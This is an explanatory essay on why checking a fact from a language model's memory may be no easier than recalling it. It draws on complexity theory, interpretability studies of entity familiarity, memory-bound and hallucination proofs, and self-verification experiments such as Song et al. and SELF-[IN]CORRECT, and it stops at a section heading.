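# Why verifying a recalled fact may be no easier than recalling it

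## What it means to check a fact from memory

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters. A great deal of factual information ends up in these weights, and researchers call it parametric knowledge. They call it closed-book answering when a model has to answer from this knowledge alone, without documents, a search engine or other tools.

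Closed-book answers are sometimes wrong. A common remedy is to ask the same model, or another one, whether the answer is true. Producing the answer is called recall or generation, and judging it is called verification or checking. The answer being judged is the candidate answer. The remedy is appealing because a solution is often much easier to check than to find. Whether this holds for a recalled fact depends on what information the checker can use.

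### Problems whose solutions carry a test

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a search. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails twenty-two times before reaching 83, which works. They might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7² and get the factors at once, but few numbers have such an easy shortcut. If somebody else proposes 83 × 97, checking it takes one multiplication. The checker can do this even after failing at the search, without knowing how the other person found the factors or trusting that person, because the two numbers and the statement of the problem contain everything the check requires.

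Computer science has a formal version of this difference. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP contains, roughly, the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A standard example from NP is graph colouring, which involves colouring the points of a network with a fixed number of colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring can take far longer than checking one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the model GPT-4 on this problem and checked its colourings with a single loop that compared the two ends of each line.

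Every problem in P is also in NP. It is an open question whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trace one kind of gap between generating and verifying to P and NP and call generation "provably harder" for many problems, which is a stronger claim than an unproved conjecture can support. Similarly, no known method for ordinary computers factors large numbers in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

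### How the intuition reached AI

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued influentially that "evaluation is easier than generation" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He was discussing how people could supervise AI systems that do research on AI safety. He cited the belief that P and NP differ, then extended the claim to sports, smartphones, employees and scientific papers. He estimated that a paper for a leading machine-learning conference may take more than a thousand hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about twelve hours judging it. He also gave exceptions. For example, signing one's name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is one's signature. He left open how much easier evaluation remains without feedback from the world, as when a reviewer judges code without running it. Someone checking a fact from memory is in a similar position, because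 they can't look it up.

The AI researcher Jason Wei discusses the "asymmetry of verification" in an essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). In Wei's examples, a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei also argues that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, a rule he calls "verifier's law." This rule explains much of the interest in the subject, since a developer with a quick and reliable check can have a model make many attempts and reinforce the good ones.

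Later work often assumes the asymmetry. *Variation in Verification* (2025) cites Wei for it and warns against paying for the most expensive models as checkers where simpler ones might do. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) lists it among its assumptions about language models, on the grounds that most people agree that P and NP differ and that models are "aligned with majority people". This is weak support, because the conjecture concerns how running times grow with problem size, and its popularity is no evidence of how well a model checks anything.

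Stechly and colleagues had already objected that the argument from complexity should be irrelevant to language models to the extent that the models are doing approximate retrieval, that is, reproducing something close to their training text. One can dispute this for a puzzle, because a model may write out the steps of the check and follow them. The objection is harder to dispute for a question of plain fact, since there are no steps to follow and checking the answer is mostly retrieval.

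### A claim that carries no test

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the claim that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk, a nightclub in Manchester. Nothing in the wording of the claim shows whether it is true. With another band's name in place of Oasis, it would be just as grammatical and, to someone who does not know the history, just as believable. Sutton (2001), writing about how an AI system could verify what it knows, made a related point with the sentence "there is a book on the table". The sentence is easy to say, but verifying it involves sights and touches that are very complex to describe.

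The difference from factoring is clearer if one treats a problem as a list of constraints on the answer, as *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* does. On that account, a wrong candidate is useful because checking it against the problem exposes the constraint it violates. For the factors of 8,051, the decisive constraint is that they multiply to that number, which anybody can check. The Boardwalk question has some easy constraints, such as that the answer must be a band and a famous one, and these rule out absurd candidates. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues note that a checker can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London". The remaining constraint is that the band played its first concert at the Boardwalk, and testing that means answering the original question.

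Other facts can rule out a few answers. The Boardwalk closed in 1999, so a band that formed in 2005 cannot have started there. But a checker without sources has to recall both dates too.

An open-book checker, which can consult documents or search the web, is much better placed to verify a fact. It can look up the early history of Oasis and compare. Wei's essay gives the example of BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Solving one often means going through hundreds of sites, but checking a proposed answer is often much quicker because the checker can search for that answer directly. Wei also observes that people can make checking easier than solving by doing some of the work beforehand. For example, checking the answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key. Documents serve as the answer key for a factual claim, and a closed-book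 checker doesn't have them.

Closed-book checking, like checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, means doing the work again, but it is less likely to catch a mistake. The digits determine the right sum, so a careful second addition can expose a slip in the first. Someone checking the name of the band in the Boardwalk question cannot work it out from the question's wording and has to go back to the same memory. If that memory is wrong, the second attempt may well repeat the error.

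### How a language model stores and recalls a fact

In training, a model predicts how a passage continues from the text so far. Suppose a passage says that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk. Just before the club's name, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable there. After many such shifts, the model may complete the sentence correctly, and in that sense the fact is in the weights, although they contain no entry for Oasis that one could look up. To answer a question, the model uses its weights and the text of the question to calculate a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the wording of the question affects the calculation, two questions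 about the same fact can produce different answers from the same weights. Calderon and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether methods that examine a model's internal states can reliably tell if it has stored a given fact. They test its behaviour instead. They show the model the original text up to the point where the answer would come, and count the fact as encoded if the model supplies the answer more often than not, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it.

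### The forms a check can take

A closed-book check is itself a question to a model, and it can take several forms. For the candidate answer "Oasis" they look like this:

| Form of check | Example | Success by blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Did Oasis play its first concert at the Boardwalk club? | One time in two |
| Multiple choice | Which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club: Blur, Oasis, Pulp or Suede? | One time in four |
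| Asking again openly | Which famous band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club? | Hardly ever |
| Asking in the other direction | At which club did Oasis play its first concert? | Hardly ever |

When the candidate answer in a yes/no question is right, or a multiple-choice question includes the right option, the model only has to accept it or pick it out. This is recognition, which is like finding a name on a list instead of remembering it. A correct verdict in these forms is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct answer to an open question, because guessing succeeds more often.

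Yes/no questions are also vulnerable to agreement bias, a tendency to answer yes to a claim whether or not it is true. A model that always says yes gets every true claim right, so an experimenter has to include believable false claims to test whether it can check facts. The proportion of false claims also matters. Davidson and colleagues point out that if one claim in ten is wrong, a checker has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to do better than saying yes to everything.

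Multiple choice doesn't let a model simply answer yes, but the result depends on the wrong options. Calderon and colleagues used three wrong options for each question, similar to the right answer in type and theme, and shuffled the order so that the right answer appeared equally often in each position. *Mind the Gap* (2024) by Song, Zhang and colleagues uses "multiple choice" for a different test, in which a model labels a single answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" and the probability of "Correct" becomes the answer's score. In the table's terms, this is a yes/no check. In the same study, models also wrote a justification and then gave a mark from 1 to 10, or compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

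One way to check a candidate answer is to ask the model the open-ended question again without showing it the candidate. A person or program then compares the model's new answer with the candidate. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, provided the question has only one right answer. If they agree, they may both be wrong in the same way.

Asking a question in the other direction means including the candidate answer and leaving out another part of the claim. Calderon and colleagues name the two directions by the order of the source text. The answer to a direct question is the person, place or thing that appears later in the text, and the answer to a reverse question is the one that appears first. An article about Oasis mentions the band before the club, so "Which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club?" is a reverse question. Checking the answer by asking "At which club did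 Oasis play its first concert?" is a direct question.

### The argument against checking from memory

Song and colleagues put the case against such checks briefly. They hypothesised that whether a model can answer a trivia question depends solely on whether its training included the fact, so that verification adds little. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The claim contains nothing that settles whether it is true.
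2. A closed-book checker therefore has only parametric knowledge to judge it by.
3. If the checker is the same model as the answerer, this knowledge is in the same weights.
4. A fact that is missing from the weights is therefore missing for both, and no check can supply it.
5. So a fact that the answerer failed to produce is out of the checker's reach as well. **This step does not follow.**

The argument holds for the missing fact itself. A checker may still reach the right verdict by luck, or rule out a candidate using other facts, as with the band that formed too late, but neither adds the missing fact to the weights. The third statement holds only for a model that checks itself, because a different model has different weights and may have stored the fact the first one lacks.

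The last statement assumes that the checker has the same access to a fact as the answerer because both draw on the same store. That would follow if a model always produced every fact it had stored, whatever the question. But the answer depends on the question as well as on the weights, and the checker gets a different question, one that includes the name "Oasis". The output differs too. Davidson and colleagues point out that a verdict is usually a choice between two words, whereas the model has to assemble an answer from its whole vocabulary.

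Experiments give some support to both sides of the distinction. Song and colleagues found next to no gain when models filtered their own trivia answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models and found the larger gains from checking in mathematics and logic. Both results fit the first four statements, but neither establishes the fifth, because a small average gain does not show that checker and answerer fail on the same facts for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues have more direct evidence against the fifth statement. They trained models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to judge claims about these facts before they could produce the answers, so for a time a model could check a fact but not recall it with the same weights. Calderon and colleagues likewise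 found stored facts that models picked out from a list but did not produce in answer to an open question.

A check that draws on memory differently from recall can also be less reliable than recall. When Davidson and colleagues later trained the models to give a new answer in place of the old one, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both answers in yes/no checks.

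## Two ways to check a fact, and what each requires

A yes/no check gives a model a name, such as "Oasis", that it may have failed to produce itself. The model can check by recall and comparison, answering the Boardwalk question first and then comparing its answer with the name. Or it can check by judging the fit, using the name as a cue and judging how well the whole claim fits what it has stored, without producing its own answer.

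Suppose a question has one right answer, T. A model gives T with probability 0.30, a false answer F with probability 0.40, and each of ten other false answers with probability 0.03. Sampling one answer from the model gives T 30 per cent of the time, but always taking the most probable answer gives F every time.

### Recalling the answer and comparing

A checker that recalls an answer and compares it with the claim can fail in every way that recall can. If it always recalls the most probable answer, which is F, it accepts F and rejects T. If it recalls nothing, it can't make the comparison.

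Checking a candidate against a new answer drawn at random helps slightly. The new answer matches F 40 per cent of the time and T 30 per cent of the time, so the checker rejects the truth seven times out of ten. But it almost always rejects the ten rare answers. If the candidates are also random samples from the model, 35 per cent of those that pass are true, compared with 30 per cent before the check.

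Requiring more answers to match makes this worse. If two new answers must both match the candidate, the share of passing candidates that are true falls to just under 30 per cent, and if four must match, to 19 per cent. Repeated agreement selects the answer the model gives most often, which in this example is false.

Recall and comparison does have one advantage. A checker that answers before it sees the candidate can't be influenced by agreement bias.

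### Judging how well the candidate fits

The simplest way to judge fit is to look at the probability the model gives the candidate. Suppose a checker accepts any candidate with a probability above 0.20. It rejects the ten rare answers and accepts T, which recalling only the top answer would have missed, but it also accepts F. Of the random samples it accepts, 43 per cent are true (0.30/0.70).

| Checker | Accepts F | Accepts T | Accepts a given rare answer | Truth among accepted samples |
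|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the top answer and compares | Always | Never | Never | 0% |
| Draws one new answer and compares | 40% | 30% | 3% | 35% |
| Accepts probabilities above 0.20 | Always | Always | Never | 43% |
| Accepts probabilities above 0.35 | Always | Never | Never | 0% |

The checker raised accuracy from 30 to 43 per cent by discarding unlikely answers, using only the answerer's probabilities. No threshold can accept T and reject F, because F has the higher probability. If T and F swapped probabilities, filtering at 0.20 would give 57 per cent accuracy, while taking the top answer would give 100. To find out whether checking adds anything, an experimenter therefore has to compare it with the model's top answer as well as with random samples.

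To choose the true answer T over the false answer F, a checker needs a score that depends on something other than how likely the model is to recall each answer. A yes/no question might provide one. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for T and 0.3 for F, the checker can correct the model's top answer. But putting an answer into the question doesn't guarantee that the true one will score higher.

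The models that Davidson and colleagues trained on invented facts seem to have used the candidate answer as a cue. They judged claims well above chance before they could produce the answers themselves, which they couldn't have done by recalling an answer and comparing it with the candidate. A checker that uses that method but nearly always recalls the wrong answer rejects almost every claim, true or false, and so scores about 50 per cent on an even mix. The models also still accepted answers that had been replaced, whereas a checker that recalled the new answer would have rejected the old one.

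Alternatively, a model given the name of an invented cure could recall which disease it treats and compare that with the disease in the claim. The cure's name would still be the cue, but the model would be recalling the fact in the other direction, from cure to disease, instead of judging whether the two match. Davidson and colleagues also told their models to reason before answering, so a model could have tried either method or both.

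### Signals that a name is familiar

Researchers have found signals of familiarity inside models, mostly for the names in a question, that appear before the model recalls any particular fact. These signals make it easier to believe that a model can judge the fit.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied two sizes of the Gemma 2 model with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found one component active almost only on known entities and another active almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. For example, the first responded to "12 Angry Men" and the second to "20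 Angry Men".

They then strengthened these components to test whether they affect the model's behavior. Strengthening the unknown-name component made the smaller chat model refuse to answer almost all of 100 test questions. In one example, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer when the known-name component was strengthened. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

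Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name component also suppresses part of the mechanism that carries facts about an entity to the point where the model writes its answer. So familiarity may help determine whether the model recalls a fact at all.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that lead to a refusal are active by default, and components for known names and answers suppress them. The name Michael Batkin didn't activate the known-name components, so the model declined to say which sport he plays. When the researchers activated those components, it named a seemingly random sport.

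Lindsey and colleagues also traced a mistake that the model made without intervention. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name components were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. The researchers suggest that the model answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it didn't know the answer. They caution that they have probably found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and activating the unknown-name components wasn't enough to make it refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

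The Karpathy case is a single example, but *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) found the same separation in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study compared famous names with obscure and invented ones in four categories. Before a model began to answer, a measure of its internal activity distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 at every size. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure also separated famous names from real but obscure ones, so the models weren't only reacting to strange spellings.

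Correct answers depended much more on model size. From smallest to largest, the models gave fully correct answers for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Strict marking and cut-off answers partly explain the low scores, but more lenient marking still gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The measures that detected famous names well were poor at telling right answers about famous athletes from wrong ones.

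A signal that responds to the name in the question can't help the model choose between F and T, because both are candidate answers to the same question and the signal is the same for each. At best, it indicates that the model may not be able to answer. Applying the signal to the candidates' names doesn't solve the problem either, since two famous bands are both familiar and only one is the right answer.

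A model can also judge directly whether it can answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this judgement a "feeling of knowing", a term from psychology. They disrupted the name in a question, then restored the model's internal states one layer at a time. The judgement recovered most strongly about two-thirds of the way through the layers, while an earlier study had located factual associations about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues don't claim that this proves a separate mechanism.

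In their training experiments, they taught seven models new facts. Every model then answered more questions correctly, but in six the judgement became worse at predicting which answers would be right. In the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 39 to 51 per cent while the AUROC of the judgement fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Training the judgement improved it in all seven models, usually with little effect on accuracy, although the smallest model's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. Recall and the judgement about recall can therefore change separately, and a checker that relies on such a judgement may need retraining whenever the model learns new facts.

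*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to checking a whole claim. The researchers estimated how familiar statements were from the probabilities that models assigned to their words. On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false ones, with fictional and artificial ones less familiar still. Familiarity therefore carries some information about truth. But an average doesn't help with an error like F, to which the model assigns a higher probability than the truth.

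### How much a checker has to store

A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. Naming one of N equally likely answers takes log₂ N bits, because each bit halves the remaining possibilities. That is 3.6 bits for twelve possible answers and 8.5 bits for the 365 possible birthdays.

A checker that gives the right verdict on all 365 dates accepts only one of them, so it has enough information to name the birthday. Checking needs less information than recall only if the checker is allowed to accept some wrong dates. Checking might seem to take about an eighth of the information needed to recall the birthday, but that figure compares a single verdict with a complete answer.

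Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out the saving. They treat checking as membership testing, which means deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. Computer scientists have long had compact ways to do this. A Bloom filter, for example, never rejects an item that belongs to the set, but saves memory by accepting some items that don't. If a checker accepts every fact and also accepts a proportion ε of false claims, it needs

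log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

The formula applies when facts are rare among plausible claims. One bit is enough if the checker may accept half of all false claims. Limiting that to one in ten takes 3.3 bits, and one in a hundred takes 6.6. For birthdays, limiting it to an average of one of the 364 wrong dates takes 8.5 bits, about as much as storing the date itself.

A checker also needs less memory if it may reject some facts. Guo and Li's more general formula covers both kinds of mistake. It gives 6.6 bits per fact for a checker that accepts one false claim in a hundred and rejects no facts, and 5.5 bits if the checker may also reject one fact in ten.

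The formula suggests one way a model could recognise far more than it recalls. Imagine a checker with only 3.3 bits about each person's birthday. It accepts the right date and about 36 wrong ones. On an even mix of true dates and randomly chosen false dates, it is right 95 per cent of the time. But if someone asks for the birthday, it can only guess among the 37 dates it accepts, and it is right less than 3 per cent of the time. A model that scores well on yes/no questions may therefore have stored only part of the fact, in which case no rewording of the question will bring out the rest. This checker is idealised and doesn't show how language models store birthdays.

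Guo and Li also considered a checker that gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. They proved that when memory is limited, the most efficient checker gives every fact the same high confidence, gives some false claims exactly that confidence too, and gives the rest zero. Any threshold high enough to remove the accepted false claims therefore removes all the facts as well.

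Guo and Li tested the theory by training small networks to tell 15,145 random strings of letters from all other strings of the same length. The networks gave a noticeable share of the wrong strings the same high confidence as the right ones. Their scores required about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li then fine-tuned a pretrained language model on 10,000 book numbers or random 13-digit numbers, and its scores required 14 to 22 per cent more information than the minimum. These results support the theory for models trained to judge facts that follow no pattern, but Guo and Li didn't test whether the same models could recall the facts.

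Guo and Li argue that the limit applies to any procedure that ends by accepting or rejecting a claim, including a chain of several checks. Such a procedure can accept fewer false claims by rejecting more facts, but it can't overcome the limit on what the model has stored. This leaves two ways to improve a check. One is to provide documents, which add information from outside the weights. The other is to ask a better question, which may help if the checker isn't using everything it has stored.

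### From the errors of a checker to the errors of an answerer

In Guo and Li's theory, limited memory causes errors even if training covered every fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain errors about facts that training did not cover. They reason that a model can avoid generating errors only if it can, in effect, tell them from valid responses, so they connect generation to a classifier, a program that sorts responses into valid ones and errors.

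The classifier is the language model itself with a threshold. It accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/e, where e is the smallest number of plausible wrong responses to any question. Half of the test cases are valid responses from the training distribution, which the proof assumes to contain no errors. The other half are wrong responses chosen uniformly at random from the plausible ones. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

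generation error ≥ 2 × classifier error − v/e − δ.

Here v is the largest number of valid responses to any question. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and the frequency of those responses in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions. Later training can increase δ. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which the inequality allows because the model is badly calibrated.

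Much of the factor of two comes from the different scales of the two errors, so it doesn't show that generation is twice as hard as checking. A classifier that guesses is wrong half the time, while an answerer that guesses among hundreds of possibilities is wrong nearly every time. For questions with exactly one right option among C, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without δ in which the factor is 2(1 − 1/C), or 1 when there are two options. The classifier error in this version is the lowest that any model of the given type can reach with any threshold.

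#### Which wrong answers the classifier faces

The wrong responses in the test are random plausible errors, not the errors the model is most likely to make. In the example with F and T, there are eleven wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The classifier accepts F and T and rejects the others. A wrong answer chosen at random is F one time in eleven, and half the test cases are wrong answers, so the classifier is wrong in 1 of 22 cases, or 4.5 per cent.

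Twice this error is 1/11, and v/e is also 1/11, so the right-hand side is zero even before subtracting δ. The inequality therefore gives no useful limit here, although the model's random answers are wrong 70 per cent of the time. A model can classify well and still generate badly, but poor classification does imply poor generation if the other terms are small.

The same checker is much less accurate when it judges the model's own answers. It accepts F, which makes up 40 per cent of them, so it is right only about the other 60 per cent. If it judges T and F equally often, it is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy depends on where the wrong candidates come from, and the model's own mistakes are the hardest to catch with a check based on the model's probabilities.

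The inequality also doesn't compare an open question with a yes/no question about the same fact. Its classifier uses the probability that the model assigns to each response as an answer to the open question, without prompting the model to say whether the response is true. The inequality therefore doesn't show whether including a candidate answer in the prompt can help the model retrieve a fact it failed to recall.

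#### Facts that follow no pattern

The inequality is most informative about arbitrary facts, whose answers don't follow from anything else the model has learned. Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

In their theory of such facts, the right answer to each question is chosen at random, independently of the others. If a question never appeared in training, the training data don't favour any answer over another. An answerer can then only guess or abstain, and a checker can't tell which answer is right.

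To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the proportion of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The rate works as an estimate because, if many questions have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. With N training examples, they prove that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/e − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

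If 20 per cent of birthday examples are singletons, a well-calibrated model should therefore get at least roughly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The corrections to this lower bound are small only for large data sets. With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, they reduce it to about 18 per cent before subtracting δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the lower bound can't be much higher in general.

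*Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier version of this result, by Kalai and Vempala, in which a calibrated model makes false statements at a rate roughly equal to the "missing mass", the probability of facts absent from the training data. Both results support the view that no closed-book check can supply a missing fact, though they don't address facts that the model has stored but doesn't produce.

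### Recognition and recall in people

People also tend to recognise more than they recall. Davidson and colleagues point to dual-process theories in psychology, in which recall and recognition rely on related but partly different mechanisms. Calderon and colleagues draw a parallel with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person knows a word but momentarily can't produce it, though more effort may bring it back.

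The feeling of knowing, which Fu and colleagues looked for in models, guides this effort. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes an experiment in which people searched their memory for longer when they were more likely to succeed. But the feeling also depends on how familiar the cue is, so a familiar question can create it even when the person can't recall the answer. The Karpathy mistake resembles this, although the mechanism may be different.

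Recognition is not always more successful than recall. In *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory*, Tulving and Thomson (1973) had people study words paired with weakly related ones, such as "black" with "train". Later they gave people a different word, such as "white", and asked them to write down the words it brought to mind. People often wrote "black" but failed to recognise it as a word they had studied. When they saw the original paired words again, such as "train", they recalled many of the words they had failed to recognise.

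Tulving and Thomson explained this result by suggesting that participants had stored "train" with "black", which made "train" a better cue than the word "black" itself in a new setting. Participants had to remember whether a word was on a list, which isn't the same as judging whether a claim is true. Still, the experiment shows that seeing the right answer isn't always the best cue for remembering it, and that someone can fail to recognise a word that is still in memory.

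## When a model checks its own answers

The people in Tulving and Thomson's experiment saw words that had been on the list, but a model that checks its own work has only the answers it produced, and the right one may not be among them. Song and colleagues measured how much a model gains from such a check. They call this the generation-verification gap and define it as the accuracy of the answers the model keeps after checking, minus the accuracy of all its answers.

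### What the gap measures

Take one question, and suppose that a proportion p of the model's answers to it are right. If the check keeps a proportion t of the right answers and a proportion s of the wrong ones, it follows from the definition that

gap = p(1 − p)(t − s) / (pt + (1 − p)s).

Suppose 40 per cent of the answers are right. A checker that keeps 90 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones raises accuracy among the answers it keeps by 10 percentage points, to 50 per cent. If it keeps 85 per cent of the wrong ones instead of 60, accuracy rises by only 1.4 points.

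The gap is zero if the check keeps correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. It is also zero if p is 0 or 1, because then the answers are all wrong or all right. A question that the model gets wrong every time therefore adds nothing to the average gap, however good the checker is.

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have gone through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant, because that later training can include practice in self-improvement, which would make the results harder to interpret. They gave each model four solved examples, had it answer every question 128 times with some randomness, and then had it judge each answer once. On trivia, an answer's score was the probability the model assigned to "Correct" in the one-word verdict described earlier. The researchers kept either the top-scoring fifth of the answers to each question or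 every answer that scored at least 0.8.

### Trivia, school mathematics and sudoku

The trivia test used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection for testing factual knowledge. The table gives the results for the Qwen-2 models. Each cell shows the accuracy of all answers in per cent, followed by the gap in percentage points in brackets. For trivia and mathematics, the gap is measured by keeping the top-scoring fifth of answers.

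| Parameters | Trivia | School mathematics | 4-by-4 sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.51 (−0.06) | 26.19 (+3.39) | 0.66 (−0.09) |
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 (+0.04) | 48.82 (+5.27) | 0.62 (+0.04) |
| 7 billion | 29.09 (+0.79) | 76.42 (+4.66) | 2.09 (−0.07) |
| 72 billion | 41.45 (+0.28) | 81.69 (+2.38) | 8.82 (+16.99) |

On trivia, every gap was below one point. The test covered 21 models from six families, each with two rules for keeping answers. The 42 gaps ranged from −2.31 to +0.79, and 26 were negative.

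By the formula, if the largest Qwen-2 model had the same 41.45 per cent chance of being right on every question, a gap of 0.28 would mean that it kept right answers only about 1 per cent more often than wrong ones. In practice the chance varies between questions, and checking cannot improve results on those that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the checker may have done somewhat better than this on the rest.

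The one-word check can help with mathematics. Song and colleagues gave the models the same instruction for the school problems as for trivia, and all four Qwen-2 models gained. An answer to a school problem contains its working, so a model can find a mistake in it even without writing out a check. However, the Qwen-1.5 model with 14 billion parameters lost 5.61 points with the same check.

Song and colleagues tested the models on 288 small sudoku puzzles, each with one solution, and let them reason in writing both when solving and when checking. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model nearly tripled its accuracy, from 8.82 to 25.81 per cent, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Size alone did not guarantee a gain, since the largest Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, with 70 billion parameters each, lost almost a point.

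Song and colleagues explain the trivia result by saying that producing a fact and checking it are about equally complex. For sudoku, they suggest that the smaller models couldn't reason well enough to apply the rules, and that the pretraining data probably included worked checks of mathematics but not of sudoku. They call this analysis largely post hoc. If it is right, self-checking helps only when checking is easier than producing the answer and the model can carry out the check. Trivia would not meet the first condition, and sudoku would not meet the second for the smaller models.

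The trivia result is limited because it comes from one collection of questions and from base models that newer ones have long surpassed. The models also couldn't reason before judging trivia answers, although they could for sudoku. Song and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it appeared on a list of accepted answers, so a checker that approved a right answer in unusual wording would lose credit for it.

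### Picking the best of one's own answers

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead had a model answer each question several times, then showed it its own answers (four in the prompts they print) and asked it to pick the best. The score for generating is the accuracy of one of these answers chosen at random, and the score for choosing is the accuracy of the answer the model picks. Both scores come from the same answers, so they have the same highest and lowest possible values and can be subtracted directly.

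The researchers tested 14 models, including base models and assistants. Their factual test was TriviaQA, with 17,944 questions and no documents to consult. Their reasoning test was GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Song and colleagues also used. The table shows six of the models' percentage accuracy when generating an answer and then when choosing one.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
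| LLaMA-2 7B | 37.1 → 20.2 | 9.2 → 8.6 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.2 → 56.4 | 44.0 → 46.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 47.8 → 46.2 | 42.5 → 36.6 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 64.2 → 65.3 | 77.7 → 78.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.1 → 69.2 | 75.3 → 76.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.9 → 80.1 | 93.6 → 94.3 |

Across all 14 models, choosing was on average 0.99 points worse than generating on TriviaQA. Most of that loss comes from LLaMA-2 7B, which failed to name one of the options in about a quarter of cases, and the researchers gave each failure the score of the model's worst answer. Without this model, choosing was about 0.2 points better on average, close to what Song and colleagues found with different questions and a different check.

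The models lost an average of 0.76 points on the school problems, so in this experiment they did no worse with facts than with reasoning. They gained an average of 0.06 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The only two statistically significant gains among these 14 models were on TriviaQA, by LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo.

The model could make both gains without recognising which answer is true, by picking the one that occurs most often among the four it sees. On many questions, that will beat a random draw. Jiang and colleagues compared the model's choice with a random answer, not with its most probable answer, so we can't separate the two explanations using their figures.

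They did test whether better prompts would help the LLaMA-2 Chat models. On TriviaQA, with written reasoning added to the examples, choosing scored 0.3 to 1.8 points lower than generating. More examples improved choosing in four of six trials, but it never beat generating by more than 0.2 points. These results weaken the objection that a one-word verdict caused Song and colleagues' result, though only for models of that generation.

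Two older models, which the researchers tested separately, did better. Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA by choosing among its own answers, and Flan-UL2 gained 4.2. Both gains were statistically significant. These models' pretraining included filling in missing stretches of text, while the other models learned only to continue text from left to right. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this difference may matter, but caution that the models also differ in their training data.

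### Why an earlier study was more hopeful

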